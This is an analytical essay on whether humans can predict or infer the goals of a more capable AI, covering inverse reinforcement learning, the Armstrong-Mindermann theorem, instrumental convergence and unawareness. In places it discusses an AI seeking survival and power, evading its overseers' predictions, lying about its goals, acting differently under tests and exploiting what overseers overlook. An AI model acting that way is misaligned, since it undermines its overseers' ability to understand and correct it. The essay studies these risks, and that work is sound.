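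Board games give some idea of how far people can understand superhuman play after seeing it. Strong chess players can follow many of AlphaZero's games even if they would not have found the moves. In Go, the 37th move of AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol in 2016 astonished professionals. The move may have been beyond their understanding, or it may have belonged to a style they had not yet learned, as grandmasters have since learned some of AlphaZero's chess concepts. Some chess endgames are harder to understand. Computers have found perfect play for positions with few pieces by checking every possibility, and some of the wins take dozens of moves without any plan that a person can see. There may be no explanation of such a win much shorter than the search itself.

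It is unclear which of these cases a superhuman AI would resemble outside games. Exhaustive search becomes infeasible as options multiply, and a virus or a machine has vastly more possible designs than a chess endgame has positions. If only exhaustive search produced incomprehensible solutions, an AI would seldom find them in large domains. But an AI might also develop intuitions that surpass human ones by much more than the intuition behind AlphaGo's move did, and then its actions might make no sense even in hindsight.

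### Yampolskiy's proof

Yampolskiy argues by contradiction that nobody can predict a superintelligence's decisions. He defines a superintelligence as a system smarter than any person. If someone could accurately predict its decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would therefore be as smart as the superintelligence, which contradicts the definition.

The proof shows only that a person will fail to predict at least one of a superintelligence's decisions, not how many. Matching a superintelligence on easy questions doesn't make anyone its equal, so the contradiction arises only if the person can predict *all* its decisions. Yampolskiy allows for this, since he defines unpredictability as the inability to predict specific actions "precisely and consistently", and accepts that an observer may do better than chance.

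The inference that anyone who can predict decisions can also make them has exceptions too. If a superintelligence honestly announces its next action, a child can predict it without becoming any smarter. An engineer can similarly predict the action by running a copy of the system. So the proof, like Vinge's principle, applies only to an observer without such help. People overseeing an AI they had built and could question would often have some.

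Yampolskiy also suggests, as a rough rule, that an observer's surprise is proportional to the difference in intelligence between the observer and the agent. RandomBlue is a counterexample because it plays far worse than Deep Blue but would surprise a well-calibrated observer about as often.

He concludes that unpredictability will always make completely safe AI impossible. The proof alone doesn't support this, because an observer who can't predict an agent's exact actions may still be able to rule out a whole class of them. Deep Blue's programmers couldn't predict its next move, but they could write the program so that it chose only among legal ones.

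### Legg's theorem

The computer scientist Shane Legg proved a more rigorous result about the limits of prediction in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006). He considers endless sequences of 0s and 1s that a computer program writes out. A *predictor* is another program, which reads the symbols so far and guesses the next one. It *learns* a sequence if, from some point on, all its guesses are correct. Legg allows the predictor unlimited time, memory and data. The complexity $K$ of a sequence or a predictor is the length of the shortest program that produces it.

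Every predictor gets some sequence wrong at every single step. To build such a sequence for a predictor $p$, run $p$ and write down the opposite of each guess:

$$x_{n+1} = 1 - p(x_1 x_2 \dots x_n).$$

The program that does this contains $p$ and a short instruction to flip its answer, so it is hardly longer than $p$. A predictor that can learn every sequence of complexity up to $n$ must therefore have a complexity of at least about $n$. In symbols, $K(p) > n - c$, where $c$ is a constant that doesn't depend on $n$.

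A sequence that defeats a predictor can be very simple. Suppose a predictor first guesses 0, then always guesses that the last symbol will repeat. It will get every symbol of the sequence 101010... wrong, even though a child could spot the pattern. An observer's failure to predict something therefore doesn't prove that whatever produced it was smarter than the observer.

Legg also proves that a simple predictor can learn some sequences far more complex than itself, such as a very long random string that repeats for ever. By analogy, a mind could be much more complex than its observer and still behave in ways the observer could predict.

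The sequences that require a complex predictor are extremely slow to compute. A single short predictor can learn every sequence for which some program computes the $n$th symbol in fewer than $2^n$ steps once $n$ is large enough. Hibbard points out in *Adversarial Sequence Prediction* that for $n$ above 400, this limit exceeds one estimate of all the computation the universe has ever performed. So one short program could in principle learn any sequence the physical universe can generate, but it would need too much computing time to run in it. Real observers are limited by a shortage of computing power, which Legg's theorem does not measure because it assumes an unlimited supply.

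Hibbard then replaces the fixed sequence with an *evader*, a program that sees the predictor's guesses and tries to make them wrong. He proves that a side with enough extra computing power to simulate all its possible opponents eventually wins every round. In his experiments, simple learning programs gained memory when they won and lost it when they lost. Over a broad range of settings, one side ended up with all the memory, though frequent random choices could prevent this. For an AI that has some reason to hide its next move from its overseers, the evader is a better model than Legg's sequences. The evader's goal is still very easy to state.

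### Hidden moves and a visible goal

Unpredictable moves like Deep Blue's are no evidence for premises 2 and 3, because the goal behind them is obvious. The moves of an equally strong machine whose only goal was to have its knights on certain squares at the end of the game would be at least as hard to predict, but an observer who didn't know that goal would not know what result to expect.

To predict results with confidence, an observer must therefore already have the right goal in mind. Bostrom's reply to Vinge, which Yampolskiy quotes, relies on this. Bostrom thought that people might be able to predict a good deal about a world with superintelligence, because its creators would influence its values and its technology would let it reshape the world to fit those values. An observer could list a fairly small number of plausible values and expect the world to settle into the state that one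 of them ranks highest. If the superintelligence came to hold a value that its creators could not conceive of, that value would not be on the list. The observer could try to infer it from the superintelligence's actions, but that is a different problem from predicting the actions.

### What an observer can predict without knowing the goal

Bostrom argues that almost any final goal gives an agent reason to survive and acquire resources, which is an example of *instrumental convergence*. His definition covers whatever would raise an agent's chances of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". Survival qualifies because, as Stuart Russell put it in a line that appears in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead". Gaining information and becoming more intelligent may also qualify.

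Tarsney proves a version of this claim in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*. He represents an observer's ignorance by imagining an agent whose final goals are drawn at random, with no outcome favoured over any other. Such an agent is more likely than not to choose a path that offers everything the alternative does and something more. Suppose one path leads to outcome A, and another lets the agent choose between A and B. Half of these agents prefer B, so they take the second path. The other half prefer A, which they can get either way, and if they toss a coin, half of them take the second path too. An observer who knows nothing about the agent's goals should therefore give the second path a probability of 75 per cent. If that path offers A and 99 alternatives, the probability rises to 99.5 per cent. Survival fits this pattern if a surviving agent could do nothing and get roughly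 the future that would have followed its destruction, but could also choose other futures.

This calculation also works if A and B are outcomes that the observer cannot conceive of. So humans might anticipate some of an AI's instrumental preferences even if they could not state any of its final ones. But they would have to recognize which path leaves the AI with more options. A cow that understood that farmers want resources would still not understand why a farmer would trade a barn full of hay for a signed sheet of paper.

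Tarsney also proves that in some choices, an observer who doesn't know an agent's goal cannot predict what it will do. Suppose an agent must choose between two paths, and there are four possible outcomes. The first path lets it eliminate any one outcome and gives the other three equal chances. The second lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to a half and leaves the rest with one in six each. An agent that dreads one outcome and likes the others equally will take the first path, while an agent that wants only one outcome will take the second, since a half is better than a third. An observer who doesn't know which kind of agent it is has no basis for predicting its choice.

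Most real choices involve trade-offs. Tarsney expects instrumental convergence to be more informative about agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, which would let them bring about almost any outcome they wanted. It may reveal little about an agent that lives among many others of similar strength, where pursuing power is risky and rules out other things the agent might want.

An agent may also decline to pursue something it would find useful. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, says that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but that he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and the welfare of others. An observer who knew only that money is useful could easily mispredict what he would do. Tarsney considers agents that simply dislike seeking power, and suggests that an observer in complete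 ignorance should think this dislike no more likely than a liking for it. The odds would then still favour power-seeking, though it would never be certain. But the people who train an AI know something about how it came by its preferences, and that knowledge could shift the odds either way.

The more reliably instrumental convergence predicts an agent's behaviour, the less that behaviour reveals about the agent's final preference. If almost any final preference would lead an agent to gather energy and protect itself, seeing it do both is hardly any evidence of which preference it has.

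## Why behaviour alone does not reveal what a more capable agent wants

People often infer preferences from behaviour, and they are usually right. Someone who walks past three empty cafés to queue at a fourth probably likes the fourth best. Premise 3 is that such inference fails for some of a more capable agent's preferences. Computer scientists have turned the inference into a mathematical method, *inverse reinforcement learning*, and their results show how much it depends on assumptions.

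### From choices to rewards

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a *reward function*, which assigns a number to each thing that can happen. A program then learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. For chess, the function might be 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. For many tasks, nobody knows how to write one. Inverse reinforcement learning is a way to find a reward function that would explain the actions of a person or machine. That function then serves as a description of what the agent wants.

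Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe how economists independently developed much the same mathematics as inverse reinforcement learning. The largest application they know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Recommendations based on the estimates improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. The researchers knew which features of a road might matter to a traveller and could see where each trip ended. Someone observing a much more capable agent may not know which features matter to it or what end it is pursuing.

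The observer also needs a *behavioural model*, an assumption about how the agent gets from its reward function to its actions. The simplest assumption is that the agent always takes the best action, but real agents make mistakes. Most researchers therefore use a more forgiving one, called *Boltzmann rationality*, on which the probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of its value:

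$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q(s,a')}}.$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the value of action $a$ in situation $s$, the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action and then acts as well as possible. $\beta$ measures how reliably the agent picks good actions. If $\beta$ is 0, the agent chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows, it becomes almost certain to choose the best action. To infer a reward function, the observer compares several candidates and favours those under which the observed actions are likely.

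Economists often explain the randomness differently. Rawat and Rust note that an agent who always takes the best action can still look random to an observer who sees only part of what the agent sees. The usual formula treats the agent's hidden reasons as random shocks. That is reasonable for a driver who avoids a street because of a bad memory, but a stronger chess player's hidden reasons are not random, because nearly all of them have to do with winning.

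### The queen sacrifice

Suppose a chess engine can either make a safe move or sacrifice its queen. A weak player watching the game wonders whether the engine is trying to win or trying to lose, as a parent might when playing a child. The weak player sees only one move ahead, and gives the engine a 0.6 chance of winning after the safe move and 0.2 after the sacrifice. Suppose also that there are no draws and that $\beta = 10$.

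For an engine that wants to win, the observer takes those chances as the values of the two moves. For an engine that wants to lose, the values are the chances of losing, 0.4 and 0.8. The formula then gives

$$P(\text{sacrifice} \mid \text{wants to win}) = \frac{e^{2}}{e^{2}+e^{6}} \approx 0.018,$$

$$P(\text{sacrifice} \mid \text{wants to lose}) = \frac{e^{8}}{e^{8}+e^{4}} \approx 0.982.$$

The engine sacrifices its queen. The observer calculates that this move is about 55 times more likely if the engine wants to lose than if it wants to win. Even an observer who started out 99 per cent sure that it wanted to win should now be only 64 per cent sure.

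But the engine has seen a forced win, so the true value of the sacrifice for an engine that wants to win is 1, not 0.2. With that value, the same formula makes the sacrifice 55 times more likely if the engine wants to *win*. The observer had a sensible behavioural model and considered the right goal, and only misjudged where the move would lead.

Knowing that the engine is strong can make the error worse. An observer who reasons that strong players rarely blunder might raise $\beta$ to 20, which would increase the odds to nearly 3,000 to 1 in favour of the engine wanting to lose. But $\beta$ measures how reliably the engine picks the move that the *observer* rates highest, so raising it assumes that the engine shares the observer's poor understanding of chess and almost never fails to pick the move it considers best.

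A better way to allow for the engine's strength is to doubt the 0.2. If the observer gives a 30 per cent chance that the sacrifice wins by force for reasons the observer cannot see, the odds that the engine wants to lose fall from 55:1 to about 2.3:1. Human experts had to make a similar correction for AlphaGo's 37th move against Lee Sedol. According to *On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics* (2026), they first dismissed it as a mistake and later recognised it as decisive.

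Even an observer who never doubted the 0.2 reaches the right conclusion by the end of the game. After the opponent takes the queen, the engine can give checkmate at once, which even the weak player can see. For an engine that wants to win, checkmate is worth 1, and the observer thinks any other move is worth 0.2 now that the queen is gone. The engine gives checkmate, and that move is about 2,981 times more likely if it wants to win. Together with the earlier evidence, this makes the odds 55 to 1 that it wants to win. If the observer then corrects the value of the sacrifice, the odds rise to about 163,000 to 1.

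*Explicability?* (Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2018) discusses research on robots whose behaviour people have to interpret. It finds that the start of a plan can look inexplicable but make sense after a few more actions, and that the final state often reveals the goal.

Seeing how the game ends, however, helps only if the observer recognises that ending as something an agent might want. A spectator who has never heard of checkmate might think that chess is about keeping your pieces. This spectator sees the engine give up its queen, and a move later the game stops. Nothing after the sacrifice counts as evidence for checkmate, because checkmate is not among the goals the spectator is comparing. More games would not help much either. The engine usually protects its pieces, so the spectator would conclude that it wants to keep them and sometimes blunders, and could explain all the sacrifices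 as noise by assuming a lower $\beta$.

An observer who lacks the concept needed to understand an agent's goal may notice that every goal they can think of fits its behaviour badly, but the bad fit gives little idea of what is missing. A cow that saw a farmer trade a barn full of hay for a signed sheet of paper might decide that the farmer dislikes hay or is careless with it. The farmer now owns the neighbouring field because of the trade, but the cow cannot tell the difference between owning the field and not owning it.

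### The theorem of Armstrong and Mindermann

An agent that loses a game might want to win but play badly, or want to lose and play well. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone cannot determine which combination of goal and competence is right.

Armstrong and Mindermann divide an agent into a reward function $R$ and a *planner* $p$. The planner contains all the agent's skill, ignorance and bias. It turns the reward function into a *policy* $\pi$, which specifies what the agent does in every situation. A pair $(p, R)$ fits the behaviour if $p(R) = \pi$. They assume the observer knows the whole policy, including what the agent would do in situations that never arise, so no further observation could help.

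Any reward function at all fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner. The proof takes one line: choose the planner that produces $\pi$ whatever the reward. By itself this need not worry anyone, since countless silly theories fit any body of evidence, and scientists usually get rid of them by preferring simpler ones. The paper's main result is that a preference for simplicity does not work here. These are some of the pairs that fit a strong chess engine:

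| Planner | Reward function | What the pair says about the engine |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled | Rewards winning | It wants to win and plays well |
| The skilled planner, reversed | Rewards losing | It wants to lose and is as bad at losing as a good player is at winning |
| Ignores the reward | Zero everywhere | It wants nothing and just makes these moves |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the move it actually makes, 0 for any other | It wants to make exactly these moves, for their own sake |
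| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the move it actually makes, 0 for any other | It hates making these moves and always does what it hates most |

All five pairs predict the same move in every position. Armstrong and Mindermann call the bottom three *degenerate*.

They measure complexity as Legg did, by the length of the shortest program. Anyone who has a fitting pair can produce the policy by running the planner on the reward function, so no fitting pair can be much simpler than the policy. And anyone who has the policy can build a degenerate pair from it with a few lines of code. Hence, for some small constant $c$,

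$$K(p, R) \ge K(\pi) - c \quad \text{for every fitting pair},$$

$$K(p, R) \le K(\pi) + c \quad \text{for the degenerate ones}.$$

The degenerate pairs are therefore about as simple as any pair that fits the behaviour can be. The reversed pair, $(-p, -R)$, adds only two minus signs to $(p, R)$. If $-p$ is the planner that does with $R$ what $p$ does with $-R$, then $(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi$. Both pairs produce the same policy and are about equally simple, so we cannot use simplicity to distinguish an engine that wants to win from one that wants to lose.

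Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that, for humans, the sensible pair is more complex than the degenerate ones. To separate someone's preferences from their biases, a pair must specify exactly how strong each bias is. In one experiment, irrelevant numbers affected what people would pay for chocolate more than what they would pay for wine. Judgments about what counts as irrational also vary between cultures, and even within the same person from one occasion to another. The conjecture is less plausible for a chess engine, because the shortest description of its moves is probably a program that searches for wins. The sensible pair would then be about as complex as the degenerate ones, and still as complex as its own reversal.

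The result depends somewhat on the programming language, since someone could invent a language in which the sensible pair is written as a single character. It holds for languages in which operations like adding a minus sign take little code. Armstrong and Mindermann find that it also holds when the measure of complexity includes running time.

Even when two pairs predict exactly the same behaviour, it can matter which one is right. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a forum post about the theorem, compares such pairs to two physical theories with identical predictions. No data could show which theory was right, and a physicist could use either. But people want to know an agent's preferences for more than prediction. Someone trying to help the engine would need to know whether to help it win or lose. The pairs also imply different behaviour if the engine's planning improved. An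 engine that wanted to win would win more often, while one that had been trying incompetently to lose would start to lose.

An agent can reliably bring about an outcome it doesn't prefer, because it chooses actions and may misjudge where they lead. So even if a preference is a disposition to choose, the fact that an engine always wins doesn't show that it prefers winning. To infer an agent's preferences from its choices, an observer must also know which outcomes the agent expects.

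### What a capability gap adds

The proof applies to any agent whose competence is unknown, human or not, including one much less capable than the observer. So it gives no reason, on its own, to think that an AI's preferences would be harder to infer than a neighbour's. People understand their neighbours fairly well, and Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions, not learned from observation, about what humans tend to want and what counts as a reasonable way to pursue it.

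The competence of a more capable agent is harder to judge. A weak chess player who sees an engine lose its queen cannot tell whether this was a mistake, because the player would have to know what move would have been better. An adult watching a child lose a queen can usually see what the child overlooked.

The capability gap might also help the observer, because a highly capable agent presumably makes few mistakes and can perhaps be assumed to plan almost perfectly. That assumption would rule out a chess engine that wants to lose but is terrible at it, though not one that wants to make exactly the moves it makes, since that engine gets everything it wants. But people know that chess engines are competent because they know the aim of chess and have seen engines achieve it. They can't measure an agent's competence this way if they don't know its goal, because a failure to do what they expected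 might be a success at something else.

### When the observer's model is slightly wrong

In practice, researchers who infer rewards assume some planner, usually a Boltzmann-rational one, and accept that it is only roughly right. It therefore matters how much error this approximation can cause in the rewards they infer.

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) analyses how wrong the standard models of an agent's behaviour can be before an observer using them may infer the wrong preferences. If the observer assumes that the agent always acts optimally, any error in that assumption removes the guarantee of a correct answer. An observer using the Boltzmann model will infer a reward function under which the right policies are best, as long as the agent takes the best actions more often than the others. If the observer is wrong only about the model's parameter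 $\beta$, the inferred reward function will rank all policies correctly. But no standard model guarantees a correct answer if the observer is wrong about what the agent's actions lead to, or about how much the agent discounts future rewards.

At that stage they expected small errors of this sort to do little harm. Two years later, in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) proved that such errors can do a great deal of harm. The paper measures the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, when they rank all policies the same way, to 1, when one reverses the other's ranking. An error about consequences or discounting, however small, can leave the inferred reward function about 0.5 away from the true one, which Skalse and Abate describe as nearly orthogonal.

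For example, suppose one of the agent's actions sets off a coin toss, and the observer thinks the coin is fair when it lands heads 50.1 per cent of the time. The observer could add a million points for heads and minus a million for tails to the reward function they attribute to the agent. They would calculate that this addition averages zero, so they would predict the same behaviour with or without it and could not use behaviour to rule it out. But its true average is 2,000 points per toss, which may outweigh everything else the agent wants.

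Small errors in recording the agent's behaviour can make the inferred reward function almost the reverse of the true one, because two agents with very slight but opposite preferences about something behave almost identically.

These are worst cases, and an observer could rule out reward functions that contain enormous bets. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the candidates might avoid some of the trouble, as long as the true reward function remains among them. But an observer who lacks some of the agent's concepts may have excluded the true reward function without knowing it.

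Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They too prove that a tiny error in the observer's model can produce a huge error in the inferred reward, but their proof relies on an agent that deviates from the model at exactly the actions the observer happens to see, which they consider unlikely in practice. They then add a condition called strong log-concavity, which roughly requires that, as the reward for something rises, an action that has become less attractive doesn't become more attractive again. For example, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla because the chocolate gets better. Under this condition, the expected squared error in the reward is at most a constant times the average mismatch between the model and the agent's real behaviour.

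Experiments by Hong and colleagues supported this. They used simulated agents with various biases in small mazes and in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft. They also recorded ten people playing the game and trained a program to imitate them. The human players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers brought their model closer to how people really played, their estimate of where the players were trying to land became more accurate. Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues assume a single reward function fits the data best, which is seldom true, and that they never establish when log-concavity normally holds.

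Skalse and Abate study what an observer can guarantee, while Hong and colleagues study what usually happens. Even the more optimistic result offers little reassurance about a more capable agent, because the error is sure to be small only when the observer's model closely matches the agent. In the queen sacrifice, the mismatch is large, since the observer's model gives a 2 per cent chance to a move that the engine would make 98 per cent of the time. Such a mismatch is also hard to reduce. Researchers can improve a model of human players by studying the players' mistakes, but by Vinge's principle, to model an engine's play better they would have to play better chess themselves or get help from another engine.

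### Observers weaker than the agent

Research on inferring goals has mostly ignored limits on the observer's computing power. Chakraborti and colleagues noted in 2018 that almost all the work they surveyed assumed a perfectly rational observer, and that surprisingly little addressed these limits. Some more recent papers address parts of the problem.

A weak observer may be wrong about what an agent did, as well as why it did it. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, recall an experiment in which people used video to judge whether a simulated robot hand had grasped a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, and the judges rewarded it anyway. Lang and Forré propose modelling what the judges *believed* had happened, so that their approval is interpreted as approval of grasping. They prove that this can recover the judges'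 values completely if the judges' beliefs about what they see cover enough combinations of the features they care about. The method infers the weaker party's values and describes them in that party's own concepts, whereas the problem here is to infer what the more capable agent wants. It could still make an agent's preferences more predictable if developers used it in training.

Even an observer who knows an agent's goal may be unable to predict what it will do in a new situation. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, imagine an AI that chooses between two treatments. The AI and the observer both know exactly how well each treatment works on the AI's usual patients, and the observer also knows what result the AI is trying to maximise. Doctors then start to use the AI for patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure. Two models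 of the disease fit everything the observer has seen, but they imply opposite treatments for the new patients. The observer can work out only that the AI's estimate of the second treatment's advantage over the first lies between −0.4 and 0.8, on a scale from −1 to 1, and so cannot tell which treatment the AI will choose.

Bellot and colleagues show that in other cases the observer can prove that the AI will not make a certain decision, which would be useful if that decision were dangerous. The proof is easier to obtain when the new conditions were already common where the observer watched the AI. But it requires a competent AI and an observer who can see the quantity that the AI maximises, which a cow could not do when watching a farmer manage the family's reputation.

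An agent that wants people to understand it can choose actions that make its goal obvious. For example, a chess engine might avoid a baffling sacrifice if a plainer move also won. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) argues that such an agent must model how the observer infers its goal. But the paper assumes that everything in the agent's planning problem has exactly one valid description in the observer's terms, which excludes cases where the observer lacks the necessary concepts.

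People also invent goals to explain behaviour they don't fully understand. In *Can you see how I learn?* (2025), participants watched a program learn to find an exit. Some inferred that it was trying to get there "as safely as possible", although its reward function did not include safety.

### Ways to narrow the possibilities

Despite their theorem, Armstrong and Mindermann think that a few assumptions about what agents want and how they plan, which they call *normative assumptions*, might allow observers to infer the rest from enough data. For example, developers could assume that an AI's goals bear some relation to what they trained it to do. Under that assumption, it is far more plausible that a chess engine wants to win than that it hates every move it makes. Such assumptions are probably indispensable, but how well they work depends on how closely the agent resembles the agents people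 developed them for. The participants who saw a concern for safety in the maze program relied on an assumption that works well for people.

Observers can also resolve some of the ambiguity in inverse reinforcement learning by watching the agent in many different environments. In a single environment, even observers with a correct behavioural model cannot tell whether an agent gets its reward for reaching a goal or in instalments along the way. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) shows that behaviour determines the reward function only up to a quantity that depends on the agent's situation. If the agent plans optimally, watching it in enough environments can settle many such questions. More observation cannot rule out the pairs of planner and reward function in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, because those pairs already fit what the agent would do in every environment.

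Varied environments become much more useful, however, if the observer assumes the agent has some basic competence. A weak chess player could give a strong engine positions with a checkmate in one move. If the engine always takes the checkmate, and the player assumes it can find one, the player can conclude that it almost certainly wants to win. That conclusion helps the player interpret moves that are too deep to follow. But an agent might behave differently when it recognises a test, a possibility that auditing experiments have begun to examine. Simple tests also reveal only preferences about things the observer can vary, so they miss preferences about things the observer doesn't know exist.

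Asking the agent what it wants could save years of observation, but its answer is also behaviour that the observer has to interpret. An agent that says it wants to win may be telling the truth, or it may want to lose and be lying, so the observer needs an assumption about its honesty as well as its competence. Thorstad discusses the worry that agents with bad goals would have reason to hide them, and replies that many known examples of AI learning the wrong goal involve very simple systems, such as one that collected keys and ignored the chests. He says any current language model can explain why that would be a mistake. This suggests that gross misunderstandings of a task may become rarer, though an agent can explain what its developers wanted without wanting it too.

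Looking inside the agent can settle questions that its actions leave open. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, kings over tens, and Bob can beat it only if he holds the other two tens. That is unlikely, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls, which ends the hand and gives the money to whoever has the better cards. Her call is consistent with two goals that are exact opposites in this hand. She may want the money, and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob and want to flatter him by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that he will.

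If Alice were a program, an observer could read her code. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. The code would show which Alice is playing, as long as the variable labelled as her chance of winning really represents that. An observer could also look up the line of play a chess engine had calculated and find the checkmate at the end. Programmers choose labels like these in words they understand. A trained neural network has no labels, so researchers who look inside one have to work out what its parts represent using the concepts they already have.

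## Preferences that depend on concepts the observer lacks

Researchers who interpret a neural network with the concepts they already have will miss whatever those concepts cannot express. Premise 2 is that this includes some of a more capable agent's preferences. Economists have a precise account of similar gaps between people's concepts, because these gaps affect trade. A house buyer who knows that roofs can leak may forget to ask about the roof, but a buyer who has never heard of radon, a radioactive gas that can seep into cellars, cannot even think to ask about it.

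### Being unaware

The usual economic model of uncertainty assumes that a person has a complete list of the states the world might be in, but doesn't know which one is real. For example, a house buyer may know that the roof might leak, and know that they don't know whether it does. But a buyer who has never heard of radon doesn't have it on their list, so they don't know whether the cellar contains it and don't know that they don't know. Economists call this second kind of ignorance *unawareness*.

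Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini proved in 1998 that the usual model has no room for it. They made three assumptions:

- Anyone who is unaware of something doesn't know it, and doesn't know that they don't know it.
- Anyone who is unaware of something is also unaware of being unaware of it.
- Nobody can know that they are unaware of some particular thing.

The second assumption implies that the buyer is unaware of their own unawareness of radon. The first then implies that they don't know that they don't know about this unawareness. But the third implies that they don't know about it in any state on the list, and in the usual model people know whatever is true in every state. So the buyer also knows that they don't know about it, which is a contradiction.

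*Interactive Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2005) avoids the contradiction by replacing the single list with a family of lists, some more expressive than others. In the farm example, the farmer's list has eight situations and the cow's has four. A rule called a projection converts each of the farmer's situations into the one the cow would see, by leaving out the tax return. When there is hay, the gate is open and the return has been filed, the farmer has beliefs about the situations on the longer list, while the cow has beliefs about those on the shorter one. "The return has been filed" is either true or false in every situation on the farmer's list, but it is neither in the situations on the cow's.

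Being unaware of something is therefore different from thinking it impossible. Someone who is certain that the farmer has not filed the return gives filing a probability of zero, and could lose a bet on it. The cow has no probability for either filing or not filing, so it could not make such a bet.

Beliefs about other minds have the same limit. The cow can be right, wrong or unsure about whether the farmer wants the gate shut, but it can't have any belief about whether the farmer wants the tax return filed. Nor can it suspect that the farmer knows about something it has missed, because it can't conceive of anyone being aware of more than it is. The farmer is aware of everything the cow is and more, and so can work out what the cow will overlook. An AI in the farmer's position could likewise predict what its overseers would overlook, while they could not list all its options.

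This makes premise 2 precise but doesn't show that it is true. An observer can have no opinion about an agent's preference if it concerns a distinction missing from the observer's list. Whether humans would be in this position with advanced AI is a separate question, and the model of the cow leaves out something that people can do.

### Knowing that something is missing

People often suspect that they have overlooked a possibility they cannot name. Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø have studied how a reasonable person should treat that suspicion and what the person should do after discovering the possibility.

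Their 2013 paper on growing awareness proposes a rule, which they call reverse Bayesianism, for someone who discovers a new possibility. The person should shift probability to it from the old possibilities without changing the ratios between them. Suppose a spectator who knows nothing about chess gives a 60 per cent chance that an engine wants to keep its pieces and a 40 per cent chance that it wants to occupy the middle of the board. Someone then explains checkmate. If the spectator now thinks it 90 per cent likely that the engine wants checkmate, the other two goals should get 6 and 4 per cent. The rule doesn't determine how probable the new goal should be.

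In a later paper (2017), Karni and Vierø consider someone who expects such discoveries. This person adds an outcome to the list, roughly "something I can't describe", and gives it a probability and a value. The value depends on whether they dread or welcome surprises. If an observer did this and then saw the farmer trade a barn full of hay for a signed sheet of paper, they could shift some probability to a reason they have no concept for, instead of deciding that the farmer dislikes hay.

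That would prevent some confident mistakes, but it would not let the observer understand the farmer's preference. The hypothesis "something I can't describe" does not predict any particular action, so it becomes more probable only when the describable explanations fail. The observer may learn that something is missing, and perhaps how often it matters, without learning what it is.

People who suspect they lack a concept can still restrict what an agent is allowed to do, ask it to explain itself, or look for the concept. As far as anyone knows, cows do none of these things, so human overseers of an AI would be in a better position than the analogy suggests.

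### When the agent outgrows its own goal

A change in an agent's concepts can also leave its own goal undefined. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, imagines an agent that understands the world through classical physics and wants to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear in its description of the world. Its goal is now stated in terms the agent no longer uses. De Blanc calls this an *ontological crisis*, which the agent has to resolve before it can plan.

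People have such crises too. A nobleman who wants his blood to run in his descendants' veins faces a small one when he learns that blood does not carry heredity. He could instead want to pass on his genes, though a descendant ten generations later would have only about a thousandth of them. He could want to pass on the family name, or he could give up the wish. His original wish doesn't determine which he should do.

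De Blanc proposes a method for making the choice. Suppose the agent's old ontology is a list of situations with a value for each, and the new ontology is a different list. The agent looks for a translation $\phi$ that takes each new situation to an old one, or to several old ones with a probability for each. It then values a new situation $x$ at the average value of the old situations it translates to:

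$$U_{\text{new}}(x) = \sum_{y} \phi(y \mid x)\, U_{\text{old}}(y).$$

To find a good translation, the agent compares how situations behave, ignoring their names. It can predict the effect of an action directly in the new ontology. It can also translate the starting situation into the old ontology, predict the effect there and translate the result back. The best pair of translations, one in each direction, makes these two predictions agree as closely as possible, and does the same for predictions of what the agent will see.

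In the paper's example, an agent thinks it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand on the one at the right-hand end. It can step left or right, and sees only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it discovers that the corridor has five squares. De Blanc ran a simple search program ten times from random starting points and took the best translation it found. The table gives that translation, rounded, and the value of each of the five squares under the paper's goal and under a second goal added here for comparison.

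| New square | Translates to old square | Value if the goal was the right-hand end | Value if the goal was old square 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about half each | 0 | about 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The agent that wanted the right-hand end still wants it, as most people would expect. After the crisis, an agent that wanted old square 2 has a new preference, because it now values the middle of the corridor half as much as its favourite square. That is a reasonable compromise, but its programmers might not have predicted it.

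De Blanc's method also weakens the case for incomprehensible preferences, because it gives the same value to any two new situations that translate to the old ones in the same way. An agent that used it could therefore learn any number of new distinctions without coming to care about them for their own sake, except where the translation also distinguished between the situations. Programmers who understood the agent's original goal would still roughly understand its preferences, though they might be unable to check the translation for situations they could not describe.

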